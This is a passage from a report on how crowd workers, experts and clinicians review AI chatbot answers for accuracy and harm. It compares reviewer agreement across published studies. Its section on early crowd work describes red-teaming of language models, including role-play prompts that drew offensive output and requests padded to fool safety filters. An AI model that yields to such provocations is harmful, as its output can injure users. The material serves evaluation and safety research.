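After workers saw three practice examples with explanations, the share of their reasons that concerned content rose to 50%, but their accuracy rose only to 55%. Drawing their attention to a text's meaning apparently did little to help them judge it. Clark and colleagues had no expert group, and spotting machine-written text differs from spotting harm. But current models write far more fluently than GPT-3, so a reviewer who relies on spelling and style now has even fewer clues.

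Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, directly tested how factual errors affect reviewers' judgments. They had GPT-4, then a leading model, write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 words and about 50 words. Reviewers saw two answers side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie.

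From these choices the researchers calculated Elo ratings, a system that chess uses to rank players. The difference between two ratings gives the score that one answer should expect against another, counting a tie as half a win:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

| Version of the answer | Crowd's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
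| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

A long correct answer should score 59% against a long answer with several major errors when the crowd judges, and 83% when the experts do. The crowd even gave length more weight than correctness, since the long answer with major errors should score 58% against a short correct one, compared with only 31% when the experts judge.

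Finding these errors did not require a specialist. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga. The 20 experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists. They took about two minutes over each comparison, while crowd workers could submit a choice after only 20 seconds. Time and care may therefore explain much of the gap. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, which makes their ratings less precise.

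Wu and Aji then asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. This barely helped the crowd, whose accuracy ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. The experts' ratings were 1040 and 787 respectively. A reviewer who is asked which answer is more accurate still has to work out which statements need checking and then check them.

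Crowd workers also miss errors when they can check everything against a source. *LongEval* (2023) tested whether people could detect errors planted in summaries. Mechanical Turk workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than guessing. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The freelancers did not need to be authorities on the subject, so for errors of this kind, a developer may get most of the benefit of experts by hiring people whose work requires close reading.

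A larger comparison raises the possibility that crowd workers sometimes rate the wrong thing. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts and five crowd workers rated each of 1,600 computer-written summaries of news articles. One article was about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover, and a garbled summary said that the incident had been "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary an average of 2.0 out of 5 for consistency with the article, and gave an accurate summary of the same article 5.0. The crowd workers' averages were 3.4 and 3.8.

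In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed all 1,600 summaries and found almost no correlation between expert and crowd ratings, with values from 0.006 to 0.072 across the four qualities rated. Yet the crowd workers were not rating at random, because each worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four workers' ratings.

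Narayanan also found that the choice of news article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, while the program that wrote the summary explained only about 1%, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, the program explained 18% to 34%. The crowd may have been partly rating the story instead of the summary, but Narayanan does not identify the cause. Unlike the crowd, the experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which may have brought their ratings closer together.

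If the same thing happened in a safety review, reviewers might mark the toothache exchange by how worrying the subject seemed, and so give similar marks to the dangerous answer and the good one. Because the reviewers would agree with one another, the problem would be easy to miss. A developer can test for this by giving reviewers a good and a bad answer to the same question and checking whether the two answers get different marks.

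### When careful reading is not enough

Careful people still get some questions wrong if they lack the right knowledge. GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

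These non-experts had far more time and education than a typical crowd worker, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the gap. A search engine helps people who know what to look for and can tell which results apply to their case. To check the toothache answer, a reviewer only needs to find the daily limit for paracetamol. Finding out whether that limit is still safe for someone with a rare metabolic disease would be much harder.

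GPQA aimed for questions that people could not answer by searching, so it shows how large the gap between experts and non-experts can be but gives little evidence of its usual size. It also shows the limits of relying on one expert. The experts' answers matched the official ones 74% of the time, even after excluding clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect.

### When can a crowd replace an expert?

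A crowd is most likely to judge accurately when reviewers have the answer in front of them. Calpric's passages usually contained everything a worker needed. The toothache exchange lacks the daily limit, which is on the leaflet in the man's packet. A developer could save reviewers the search by showing them the leaflet with the exchange. However, *LongEval*'s results suggest that some would still skip the check, so the developer should also ask them for the result of the sum.

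Splitting a broad judgement into questions about single facts helps. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2019), Mechanical Turk workers checked whether facts from human-written summaries also appeared in a computer's summary, rather than rating the summary as good or bad. Five workers checked each fact, and the researchers took the majority answer. A program's score was the share of facts that its summaries contained.

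The researchers compared the crowd's scores with those from a slower method in which experts checked an exhaustive list of facts. The correlation was 0.81 on a set of summaries from 2005 and 0.74 on a set from 2006. The overall marks that experts gave each summary without a list had correlations of 0.81 and 0.60 with the slower method, so the crowd did at least as well using a list. These figures describe rankings of whole programs, where errors on individual summaries partly cancel out, so they do not show that the crowd was right about any particular summary.

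Splitting the task also requires clear rules. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified political texts from 14 earlier studies and had 165 crowd workers classify some of the same texts under the same rules. The three researchers, all doctoral students, agreed with one another more than the crowd agreed with them. But on one task, their agreement was only about 0.27 (Krippendorff's alpha) until they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, after which it rose to 0.64. A developer whose crowd produces inconsistent labels should therefore have a few careful people try the instructions before concluding that it needs professionals.

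Omissions are the hardest faults for a crowd to find, because nothing in the text draws attention to them. The toothache answer doesn't include a question about liver disease, and a reviewer who doesn't know that liver disease can make paracetamol more dangerous has no reason to notice. A list of what a text should include lets anyone check for omissions. Crowd workers in the summary experiment could compile the list themselves because they had good summaries to copy from, but a pharmacist would have to write the list for the toothache answer.

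The table divides the review of the toothache answer in this way.

| Question | What the reviewer needs | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer say that he can take four more tablets? | The exchange | A crowd |
| How many grams would he have taken in 24 hours, and is that above the limit? | The exchange and the leaflet | A crowd, if it has to write down the sum |
| Does the answer ask about liver disease and alcohol? | A list that includes these points | A crowd, once a pharmacist has written the list |
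| Is there anything else about this man that makes the answer unsafe? | Knowledge of what could matter | A pharmacist |

Checking 1,000 exchanges about paracetamol this way would cost about $2,700 before the marketplace's fees, compared with about $11,000 for a pharmacist to read every exchange once. This assumes that a pharmacist spends three hours on the list at $67 an hour, and that five crowd workers each receive 50 cents to check an exchange against it.

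The crowd would still miss any danger that the pharmacist left off the list. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues saw a similar problem when their sample of facts omitted important information and some programs received unfairly low scores. The developer should use some of the savings to have a second pharmacist read a random sample of the answers that passed, without seeing the list.

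## Can a crowd decide what is harmful?

A pharmacist can say whether a dose is dangerous, but no profession can settle whether a joke about an ethnic group is hateful, or whether a chatbot should help someone write an angry letter to a former partner. Developers have often given such questions to crowds. Crowd reviewers agree on them only moderately, partly because some make mistakes and partly because people have different views of harm, but a majority vote treats every minority answer as a mistake.

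### The first crowds

In 2022 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts of their crowd work. Anthropic let its reviewers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, while OpenAI looked for reviewers whose judgments would match those of its own researchers.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had workers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic invited US workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, then reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that people who write well also judge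 well. It also hired people through the freelance marketplace Upwork.

Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Two people who were each right 75% of the time, and who made independent mistakes, would agree about as often. The sample came from a collection that covered both helpfulness and harm, so the figure does not show how often the two groups agreed about harm alone.

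When workers were asked to pick the more harmful reply, each choice pushed the conversation further towards bad behaviour, so the data contained few examples of a model handling a dangerous conversation well. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise other developers to have workers pick the better reply instead.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger crowd at Anthropic. 324 US workers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from the company's models. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and could finish at least ten conversations an hour. The crowd cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attempt. Around 50 people made about 80% of the attempts.

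Payment per task encouraged some workers to save effort by repeatedly asking the model for an insulting word for some group, changing only the group and the word's first letter. The crowd also missed some weaknesses. Anthropic's staff got offensive output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an attack that did not appear in the crowd's data. Nobody in the crowd asked for malicious code either, though the instructions had not mentioned that this was possible. A large crowd produced many ordinary attacks cheaply, but the company still needed people who knew the models well.

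Anthropic then had three Upwork reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate how far the attack had succeeded. The researchers measured agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker with a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. Excluding the attacker's ratings raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55. An attacker knows what the attack was meant to achieve and may count a partial success that others would not notice.

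Ganguli and colleagues were also unsure whether workers could judge answers about making bombs or methamphetamine. Such an answer is more dangerous if the instructions work, and most people cannot tell whether they do. Workers can see that a chatbot has agreed to help with a bomb, but a developer needs a chemist or an explosives specialist to judge how useful its answer is.

OpenAI supervised its reviewers more closely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote example answers and ranked outputs for InstructGPT. OpenAI tested applicants partly on how well they recognised sensitive content. Coyne notes that the company used 75% agreement with its researchers as a flexible cut-off. The researchers also used a shared chat room to answer questions about difficult cases.

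InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time. Screening therefore probably does not explain why both figures are higher than Anthropic's 63%. The instructions may have helped labellers agree. OpenAI also compared labellers with one another, whereas Anthropic compared workers with researchers, who may have had a different idea of a good answer.

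Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the kinds of review work the company buys and describes one specialist firm's red teaming. To judge the crowd's work too, an outsider would need to know who the reviewers were, what instructions they had and how often they agreed, which are details of the kind both companies published in 2022.

### Why are answers harder to judge than requests?

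Reviewers do better when given a specific rule to apply, but they still find a chatbot's answers harder to judge than users' requests. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test for safety filters in 13 language settings, using rules drawn from 17 laws and policy documents. To check its labels, they sampled 80 items in each setting and paid ten Prolific workers per item to decide whether it broke a single rule they were shown. The workers' individual judgements matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall.

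| Type of item | Judgements that matched the label |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | 88.1% |
| Requests reworded to sound professional or official | 82.8% |
| Requests with added text designed to fool a filter | 82.8% |
| Model responses | 72.6% |

Reviewers can often tell from a request what the person wants. The workers' instructions contrasted a question about how to break into a house without getting caught with one about the legal consequences of breaking in, and almost anyone can see the difference. To judge an answer, a reviewer has to work out what someone could do with it. An answer could discuss burglary at length without helping a burglar, or warn against burglary and then mention which lock is easiest to force. The reviewer must therefore read the whole answer and may need some knowledge of locks to judge it.

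The usual gap is probably smaller than in this study, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the responses hard to classify. The safe ones engaged with a harmful request and then steered away from it without refusing, while the unsafe ones avoided openly malicious language. Safety filters also did poorly on these responses. The best filter scored 0.97 on plain requests but only 0.66 on the responses. The measure penalises both missed harms and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

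The labels came from five language models, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four of the models agreed. The 72.6% is therefore how often people agreed with the models, and the people may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed. The majority view of the ten workers agreed with the models on 82.7% of responses. Ten people making independent mistakes at the same rate would have reached about 89%, so on some responses most of the workers or most of the models probably made the same mistake.

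### How does the label depend on who is asked?

Most projects have only three to five reviewers per item, too few to show whether different groups of people see harm differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more reviewers in *DICES Dataset*. The main part of their dataset, which Oesterling and colleagues later reused, contains 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 US reviewers rated all 350, typically spending about two minutes on each conversation, or nearly 12 hours in total.

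The reviewers answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and breaches of policy. If a reviewer answered "yes" to any of these, the researchers counted the reply as unsafe for that reviewer. They recruited similar numbers of people from several ethnic and age groups. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

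Google's own trust and safety experts also labelled every conversation, with one expert giving the first label and a group of five checking it. The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Aroyo and colleagues had aimed for a sample that was about half unsafe. If the experts' labels followed that split, the majority labelled as safe about 60% of the conversations that the experts labelled unsafe.

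These experts also write the guidelines for reviewers, so the gap mainly shows how poorly a majority vote of untrained people reproduced Google's standards, not that the experts were right about harm. But a developer that wanted its own policy applied would still have got poor results from this vote.

The choice of reviewers can change whether a crowd judges a reply unsafe. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 61 of the 104 reviewers called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black reviewers, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White reviewers. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains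 the difference.

Of the whole group, 59% flagged the reply, so a majority vote would label it unsafe. But DICES deliberately included more people from minorities than a typical US sample would. The published figures imply that about 64% of the reviewers who were neither Black nor White flagged the reply. If the group had been 58% White and 13% Black, roughly matching the US population, only about 49% would have flagged it, just short of a majority. With around 25 people in each of the two main groups, that estimate could easily be ten points off. Even so, the label could change because of a recruiting decision that most users of the dataset would never think about.

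Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it may show a larger difference than most. They also analysed about 101,000 overall ratings from DICES, including ratings by people in the United States and India of a second set of 990 conversations. Their statistical model accounted for differences in how strict the raters were and how bad the conversations were. With other characteristics held constant, neither ethnicity nor gender alone made a clear difference for most groups.

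Safety ratings varied with combinations of gender and ethnicity. South Asian women were more likely than White reviewers to choose something other than "safe", while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to choose "unsafe". A developer that balanced its crowd by gender and by ethnicity separately could still have very few South Asian women. Ratings also varied with age, but the direction is unclear because the paper's text links greater age with fewer "safe" ratings and a figure caption states the opposite.

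### What does a majority vote erase?

If a third of reviewers think a reply is unsafe, a majority vote gives it the same label as a reply that nobody objects to. A filter or reward model trained on that label then treats the two replies alike. The label also doesn't show who objected. Suppose a developer hires 90 reviewers who flag the lynching reply at the White reviewers' rate and ten who flag it at the Black reviewers' rate. About 39 of the 100 will flag it, and the label will be "safe".

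Combining reviewers' answers into a single label also discards their reasons. One reviewer may object to a reply because it is racist and another because it is false, and the developer would need to fix different things. The DICES dataset keeps every reviewer's answers to all the questions, along with the reviewer's background. Any developer can keep such records at little extra cost, even if it needs a single label.

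Excluding people who often disagree with the majority can also remove minority views before anyone votes. Homan and colleagues looked for such people too, but checked their answers by hand before excluding anyone. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of belief from carelessness or a badly designed task. A developer could show reviewers some items twice, some weeks apart, because someone who gives the same unpopular answer both times is probably not guessing.

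### Whose judgement should the label express?

Coyne gives three accounts of annotation, in which reviewers extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or hold authority. Whether a minority answer is an error depends on which account the developer has in mind. The table separates evidence about facts from evidence about community opinion because they call for different reviewers.

| What reviewers provide | Whom to recruit | How to check them | How to combine their labels |
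|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement, applied to new cases | People who decide as the designers would | Gold items written by the designers, and agreement | Usually a majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement with one another | Usually a majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's opinion | A representative sample | Not by gold items or agreement | Keep the percentages |
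| A decision with its own authority | A random, representative sample | Not by gold items or agreement | By a rule that is fair to those affected |

Each account treats the lynching reply differently. If reviewers are extending the designers' judgement, whether the reply is safe depends on the safety policy. Under a policy that forbids a chatbot to treat racist violence as a game, the 35 people who called the reply safe were wrong, and the developer should retrain them. If the policy does not cover the case, the people who wrote it have to decide, because the reviewers have no judgement to extend. This keeps responsibility with the company, but the crowd cannot alert the designers to a harm they have overlooked, because the designers have chosen reviewers who think as they do.

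If reviewers are supplying evidence, the developer has to say what it is evidence of. If the developer wants to know what the US public thinks, the best estimate from DICES is that about half would flag the reply, and the developer should record that percentage instead of rounding it to "safe" or "unsafe". If it wants to know whether the reply would hurt the people it alludes to, it should give more weight to Black reviewers. Coyne cites the philosophical argument that people outside a group often cannot foresee how a decision will harm it. But the developer should ask many people from the group, since 30% of the Black reviewers did not flag the reply.

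If reviewers hold authority, the developer should ask them whether the chatbot should be allowed to give this reply, and follow their decision even if the developer disagrees. DICES cannot provide such a decision, because its reviewers were not a random sample of the public and nobody had promised to follow their answers. The developer would also need to choose a voting rule in advance. Simple majority is the usual rule, but Black users might reasonably reject a procedure in which other people outvote them every time the subject is racism. Coyne thinks minorities' votes may sometimes need extra weight.

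One objection is that reviewers can hardly have authority over a company that hires them and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that organisations can bind themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. That seems right in principle, but a developer would have to commit itself before seeing the votes, or it could keep only the results it liked. One of Coyne's own examples, "jury learning", shows the difficulty. It predicts how each reviewer would label an item and lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions, so the developer keeps much of the power.

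OpenAI tested prospective labellers for agreement with its researchers, and it said openly that InstructGPT's labels reflected those researchers' preferences. A company that chose reviewers this way but presented their labels as the public's view would mislead people. Coyne warns that such a company could seem to share responsibility for harmful outputs with its reviewers while keeping nearly all the control.

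Coyne recommends separating the questions and recruiting different reviewers for each. Specialists would judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a sample of the community would judge whether a word is offensive. The public would have authority over whether a chatbot should take sides in political disputes, while the chatbot's tone could follow its designers' taste. This division is more practical than asking one crowd whether an answer is "harmful", though it costs more. The developer must still decide what happens when the answers conflict, for example when a truthful statement offends many people, a problem Coyne acknowledges but does not solve.

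### What does the work do to reviewers?

Reviewers who look for hate and abuse have to read a lot of it, and red teamers also have to invent it. Their work is most like that of content moderators, who remove such material from social networks. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators, who blamed the job for post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The risks may differ for chatbot reviewers, because they mostly read text, while moderators often see violent images and videos.

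Before starting its red teaming, Anthropic asked trust and safety professionals how to protect its workers. Ganguli and colleagues report that the instructions warned people what they might see and told them to avoid subjects they would find too upsetting. The instructions also advised taking breaks, limiting hours and alternating the work with other tasks. Bai and colleagues add that Anthropic often invited red teamers to switch to the helpfulness task.

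Workers who reviewed others' attacks had further protection because they could not choose what the attackers had written. They could preview each conversation and skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour however many they finished, since research on moderators suggests that strict quotas add to the stress. They also shared a Slack channel with the researchers, where they could ask questions and support one another. Anthropic gave this job only to Upwork workers. Red teamers on Mechanical Turk earned money only for finished sets of conversations, so a break cost them income.

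The company then asked the reviewers how the task had made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for both "nervous" and "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". Some wrote that the work was fun.

These answers are encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards worked. Only 15 people responded, giving 49 responses in total. The survey was optional and went out through a Slack channel they shared with the people who gave them work. Anyone who had found the task distressing and left would probably not have answered. The average could also be near zero even if one person was badly affected. The survey had no comparison group without the safeguards. It covered tasks people had just finished, but some effects may appear only after months.

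Letting reviewers skip material can change the labels, though the option seems sensible. If the reviewers most upset by racist conversations skip them, the remaining reviewers may be less likely to call those conversations unsafe. The developer should record how often people skip each kind of conversation, and pay them for their time whether or not they skip. For example, if Black reviewers skipped the lynching conversation more often than others did, the developer would know that the percentage of reviewers who called it unsafe was probably too low.

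A labelling service could learn much more about how the work affects its reviewers by following them for a year, including those who leave, and comparing them with similar people who label harmless text. If it also randomly varied the daily limit on disturbing material, it could find out how much exposure harms them. Until someone does this, a developer can ask a service what its daily limit is, whether reviewers lose pay when they stop, and how many of them leave projects that involve abuse.

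## Can these services review medical answers?

A labelling service that reviews medical answers needs people for at least six different judgements, and few people are good at all of them. The table shows how each judgement applies to the answer that told the man with toothache he could take four more paracetamol tablets if he ate first.

| Judgement | Question about the toothache answer | Can a lay reviewer make it? |
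|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Would four more tablets keep him within the daily limit? | Yes, with the leaflet to hand |
| Danger | If he took them, how badly could they hurt him, and how likely is that? | Only in obvious cases |
| Omission | Should the chatbot have asked about his liver? | Only with a clinician's list of what to ask |
| Urgency | If he has already taken them, how soon does he need help? | No, though anyone can see whether the answer gives a time |
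| Tone | Is the answer clear and kind? | Yes |
| Fairness | Does the answer work equally well for people of different backgrounds? | In part |

Urgency is easy to misjudge because too much paracetamol can damage the liver before a person feels ill. A lay reviewer who reads that the man feels fine may see no reason to hurry. Judging tone is the safest task to give to a crowd, since crowd workers in Kumar and colleagues' study recognised warmth about as well as the experts did.

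A service that asks one reviewer for a single overall mark combines all six in that mark, so a kind, clear answer with a wrong dose may get a respectable score.

### Can lay reviewers recognise a bad answer?

Lay people are poor at judging whether a medical answer is correct when they have nothing to check it against. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site. Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

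The researchers recruited 300 people online for three experiments of about 100 people each. Each person read ten questions and answers, drawn at random from a set with 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. All the scores below except the first are out of 5.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
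|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

The low-accuracy AI answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on every measure, although only the difference in ease of understanding was statistically significant. The two AI columns matter more for a safety team. If it used these readers as a filter, they would reject about 13 of every 100 low-accuracy answers and let the other 87 through. They would also reject about 5 of every 100 high-accuracy answers.

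The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it looks, because the lay readers may have been right to rate the doctors' and GPT-3's answers about equally. When six physicians later compared the two sets without knowing their source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The doctors had typed short replies for a website, and some are hard to follow. When one patient asked whether medical cannabis would interact with two heart medicines and a pacemaker, the doctor began by objecting that pacemakers do not "perform" heartbeats. GPT-3's reply was vaguer but much easier to read.

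Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may also contain no outright mistake, since an answer fell into this group if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The readers were imagining themselves as patients, and a paid reviewer with clear instructions and a drug reference would probably catch more mistakes. But current models write more fluently than GPT-3, so their mistakes are probably harder to spot.

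In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told readers that the answers came from a doctor, from an AI or from a doctor with AI help. Readers trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed that a doctor had written them. Labels also affected physicians. Three who knew which answers came from the AI rated those answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. These three were not among the six who judged blind, so personal differences may explain part of the effect. A labelling service should hide the source from both lay and expert reviewers, since this adds almost nothing to its costs.

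### Who notices an unfair answer?

Judging fairness is harder to assign to one kind of reviewer. People insulted or ignored by an answer may notice the problem before a doctor does, but recognising a false belief about their bodies may take medical knowledge. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had 282 people look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Eleven were physicians, nine were specialists in health equity, the study of unfair differences in people's health, and 262 were members of the US public, whom the researchers call consumers.

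Under the instructions, an answer could be biased because it was inaccurate for some groups, left out their experiences, used a stereotype, blamed people for things beyond their control, accepted a prejudiced question without challenge, or made it harder for some people to get help.

All three groups rated 238 answers, some to ordinary health questions and some to questions written to provoke a biased reply. The table shows how many answers a majority of each group flagged.

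| Group | Answers flagged by a majority | Share of the 238 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 4 | 2% |
| Health equity experts | 19 | 8% |
| Consumers | 50 | 21% |

The majority vote hides many of the physicians' concerns. Three physicians read each answer, and they reported bias in 7.8% of their individual ratings, or about 56 flags. A majority flagged only four answers, so more than 40 of the flags probably came from a physician whose two colleagues reported no bias. The equity experts reported bias in 22% of their individual ratings, but a majority did so for only 8% of the answers.

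These questions have no answer key, so it is unclear from the figures whether consumers found real problems or flagged too much. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers brought a wider range of experience, but may also have reported bias out of caution when they lacked the knowledge to judge. The form covered only bias, so some consumers may have used it to report answers that were merely poor. The gap between physicians and equity experts also depended on the questions. Across the seven new question sets that the researchers designed to expose bias, physicians flagged 14% of answers and equity experts flagged 13%.

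The experts typically spent about a minute on each item, which is not long to read a detailed medical answer and consider six kinds of bias. The median was 1.09 minutes for physicians and 1.16 minutes for equity experts, even though some items involved comparing two answers. Half the physicians rated 344 items or more, and one rated 3,006. Consumers rated three answers each and took a median of 13 minutes in all, or more than four minutes per answer.

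In a small test with known errors, expert reviewers appear to have missed some of them. Five physicians and five equity experts read Med-PaLM 2's answers to nine questions about false beliefs that link race to biology. One answer repeated the myth that Black and White patients have skin of different thickness, and only one physician and one equity expert flagged it. Most of the experts also accepted answers that recommended older kidney-function formulas, which adjust the result for race, over newer ones that do not. The researchers suggest fatigue as one possible reason, but they did not test whether slower readers caught more errors.

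A labelling service could include errors like these among its gold items to find out which reviewers recognise them. It could also have a second specialist read every answer that any reviewer flags, instead of taking a vote. The choice of lay reviewers matters too, since younger consumers reported more bias than older ones, and Black consumers more than White ones.

### OpenAI's clinician review

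Some developers recruit clinicians themselves. OpenAI, for example, has a Global Physician Network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on ChatGPT's mental health answers in the months before October 2025, when OpenAI published the results. The project shows what a developer can do with its own network, but it is little evidence of how well the people supplied by a labelling service would do.

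Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared a new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Responses reviewed | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

These are relative falls, and OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. If GPT-4o gave an undesired response in 50 of 100 suicide conversations, the new model did so in 24, but if GPT-4o did so in 10, the new model did so in about 5. The rates would overstate how often undesired responses occur in everyday use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong.

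OpenAI's headline figure is larger, a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of its standards. The company itself estimated this for real ChatGPT traffic, comparing the new model with the August version of GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, so the clinicians' review neither confirms nor contradicts it.

The review measures progress towards OpenAI's idea of a good answer. The company wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, and outside experts checked them. If the clinicians who wrote model answers for training also rated the new model, they may have preferred answers that resembled their own. OpenAI does not say whether this happened, or whether the reviewers knew which model had written each response. Shekar and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the source could affect the ratings.

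Clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. That agreement is weaker evidence of reliability if they called few responses undesirable, because they would then agree more often by chance. At 74% agreement, Cohen's kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician called half the responses undesirable, but only 0.19 if each called a fifth undesirable. In either case, about a quarter of the paired judgements conflicted, and a bad answer to these questions could contribute to a death.

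### Why did three psychiatrists disagree?

Jafari and colleagues looked more closely at why such conflicts arise. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user says outright that they are drinking much more than before, while another mentions only that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate". Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered each message, producing the 360 responses.

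The three psychiatrists had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience and had all trained in the United States. After a 90-minute calibration session, each rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. Together they gave 8,640 ratings.

The table shows the ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings, followed by each psychiatrist's average score.

| Quality | ICC | A | B | C |
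|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

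Under the guideline the researchers used, any ICC below 0.40 is poor, and the ICC for every quality is below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The psychiatrists disagreed a good deal about every topic. The researchers emphasise that disagreement was greatest about suicide and self-harm, but the average deviation from the mean rating was slightly higher for responses about hallucinations (0.602 points) than for those about suicide (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). Responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the lowest average deviation, at 0.461. For comparison, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 have an average deviation of 0.67, and ratings of 4, 4 and 5 have one of 0.44. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest.

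#### What the interviews add

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked of every response, "could this hurt someone?" If the answer was no, A was usually satisfied, even when the response offered little help. B worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and never try again. C thought that a response could suit one culture and be wrong for another, and wanted chatbots to disclose how little information they have about the user.

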